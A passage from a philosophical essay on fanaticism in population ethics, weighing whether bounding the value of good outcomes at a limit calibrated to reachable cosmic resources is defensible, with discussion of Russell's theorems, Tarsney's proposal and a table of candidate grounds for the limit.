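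Critics can also argue that calibration achieves too little to justify its drawbacks. Someone who sets K at E should still risk a flourishing galaxy for a one-in-nine-billion chance of filling the universe, and anyone who accepts that gamble has little reason to be shocked by longer odds. They must also accept conflicts with ex ante Pareto and, on some versions, a dependence on distant civilisations. The total view avoids both problems in ordinary finite cases.

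One of Russell's theorems supports fanaticism. It assumes the Sure Thing Principle, stochastic dominance, some simple comparisons between gambles, and the principle that a known background should not affect our choices. It also assumes Compensation between nearby and distant lives, for bad outcomes as well as good ones. Together these assumptions imply fanaticism about good outcomes, bad outcomes or both. Russell's function with separate limits for nearby and distant lives avoids this result because it violates Compensation. Russell finds this strange because on such a view "the universe can mysteriously run out of room" for more value.

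Calibrating a value function to reachable resources does not explain why additional good would be worth less if it could exist. The shortage of matter in the reachable region only limits how much good can exist.

The reply to the fanatic is that unlimited value has serious problems of its own. Combining the total view with expected value is attractive because a few simple principles seem to settle everything. Russell argues that this simplicity disappears once there are infinitely many possible outcomes, because the theory can no longer rank many gambles and has to give up or restrict several of its principles. This matters in practice because, on the rough distribution for E, a fanatic should give almost all their attention to the 2% chance that good has no finite limit, and may then be unable to compare ways of pursuing it.

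Russell does not endorse either side. He also considers Tarsney's proposal that stochastic dominance is the only rule for comparing gambles. On that proposal, many fanatical gambles are neither better nor worse than the safe option, so either choice is permissible. This requires no limit and no K. But it also means that someone who gives up a certain good for a tiny chance of a vast one has often done nothing wrong, which is part of what opponents of fanaticism wanted to deny.

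### Whether other moral parameters are less arbitrary

Most moral theories contain numbers that nobody can fix exactly. A critical-level theory needs a level of wellbeing above which a new life improves the world. A theory that gives priority to the worse off needs a rate at which that priority declines as wellbeing rises, and anyone who ignores small probabilities needs a threshold for what counts as small. Even the total view needs a zero point for wellbeing and an exchange rate between happiness and suffering.

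Some of these numbers matter more in practice than K does. Creating a trillion people, each with a wellbeing of 0.15, would make the world much better if the critical level is 0.1, and worse by the same amount if it is 0.2. Raising K from 10^35 lives to 10^58 would make no noticeable difference to any choice that affects only people on Earth, though it would matter enormously to a civilisation deciding how much of the universe to risk.

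So imprecision is not a special objection to calibration. But calibration does rely on an unusual kind of evidence. We choose a critical level by thinking about which lives are worth creating, and an exchange rate by thinking about how bad suffering is, but we choose K by measuring the expansion of space. The possible grounds for a limit also differ from each other far more than reasonable views about a critical level do.

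| Ground for the limit | Where it would be, in lives |
|---|---|
| How many people one person can know well | About 150 |
| The size of the present population | 8 × 10^9 |
| Refusing a 0.1% gamble in place of Common-sense utopia | At most about 10^21, if the utopia lasts a billion years |
| Attainable resources | 10^35 to 10^93 on the main estimates |
| The variety of possible experiences | Unknown |
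| The evidence a physical mind could ever have | Around 10^(4 × 10^122), if one life is the unit |

Setting the scale by attainable resources is among the hardest choices to defend as a claim about how good outcomes are, because it has the least to do with anything people value. It is easier to defend as a rule for making decisions. Physicists, for example, require 5σ before they announce a discovery. That convention is reasonable because it prevents most false alarms without ruling out real discoveries, but nature does not single out the number, and a field with different data could reasonably choose another. A K near E could be justified in the same way if it keeps remote possibilities from overwhelming likely ones while leaving the reachable universe worth caring about. But this justification would support a broad range of values for K, and it would give no reason to think that a happy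 life matters less once 20 billion galaxies are full.
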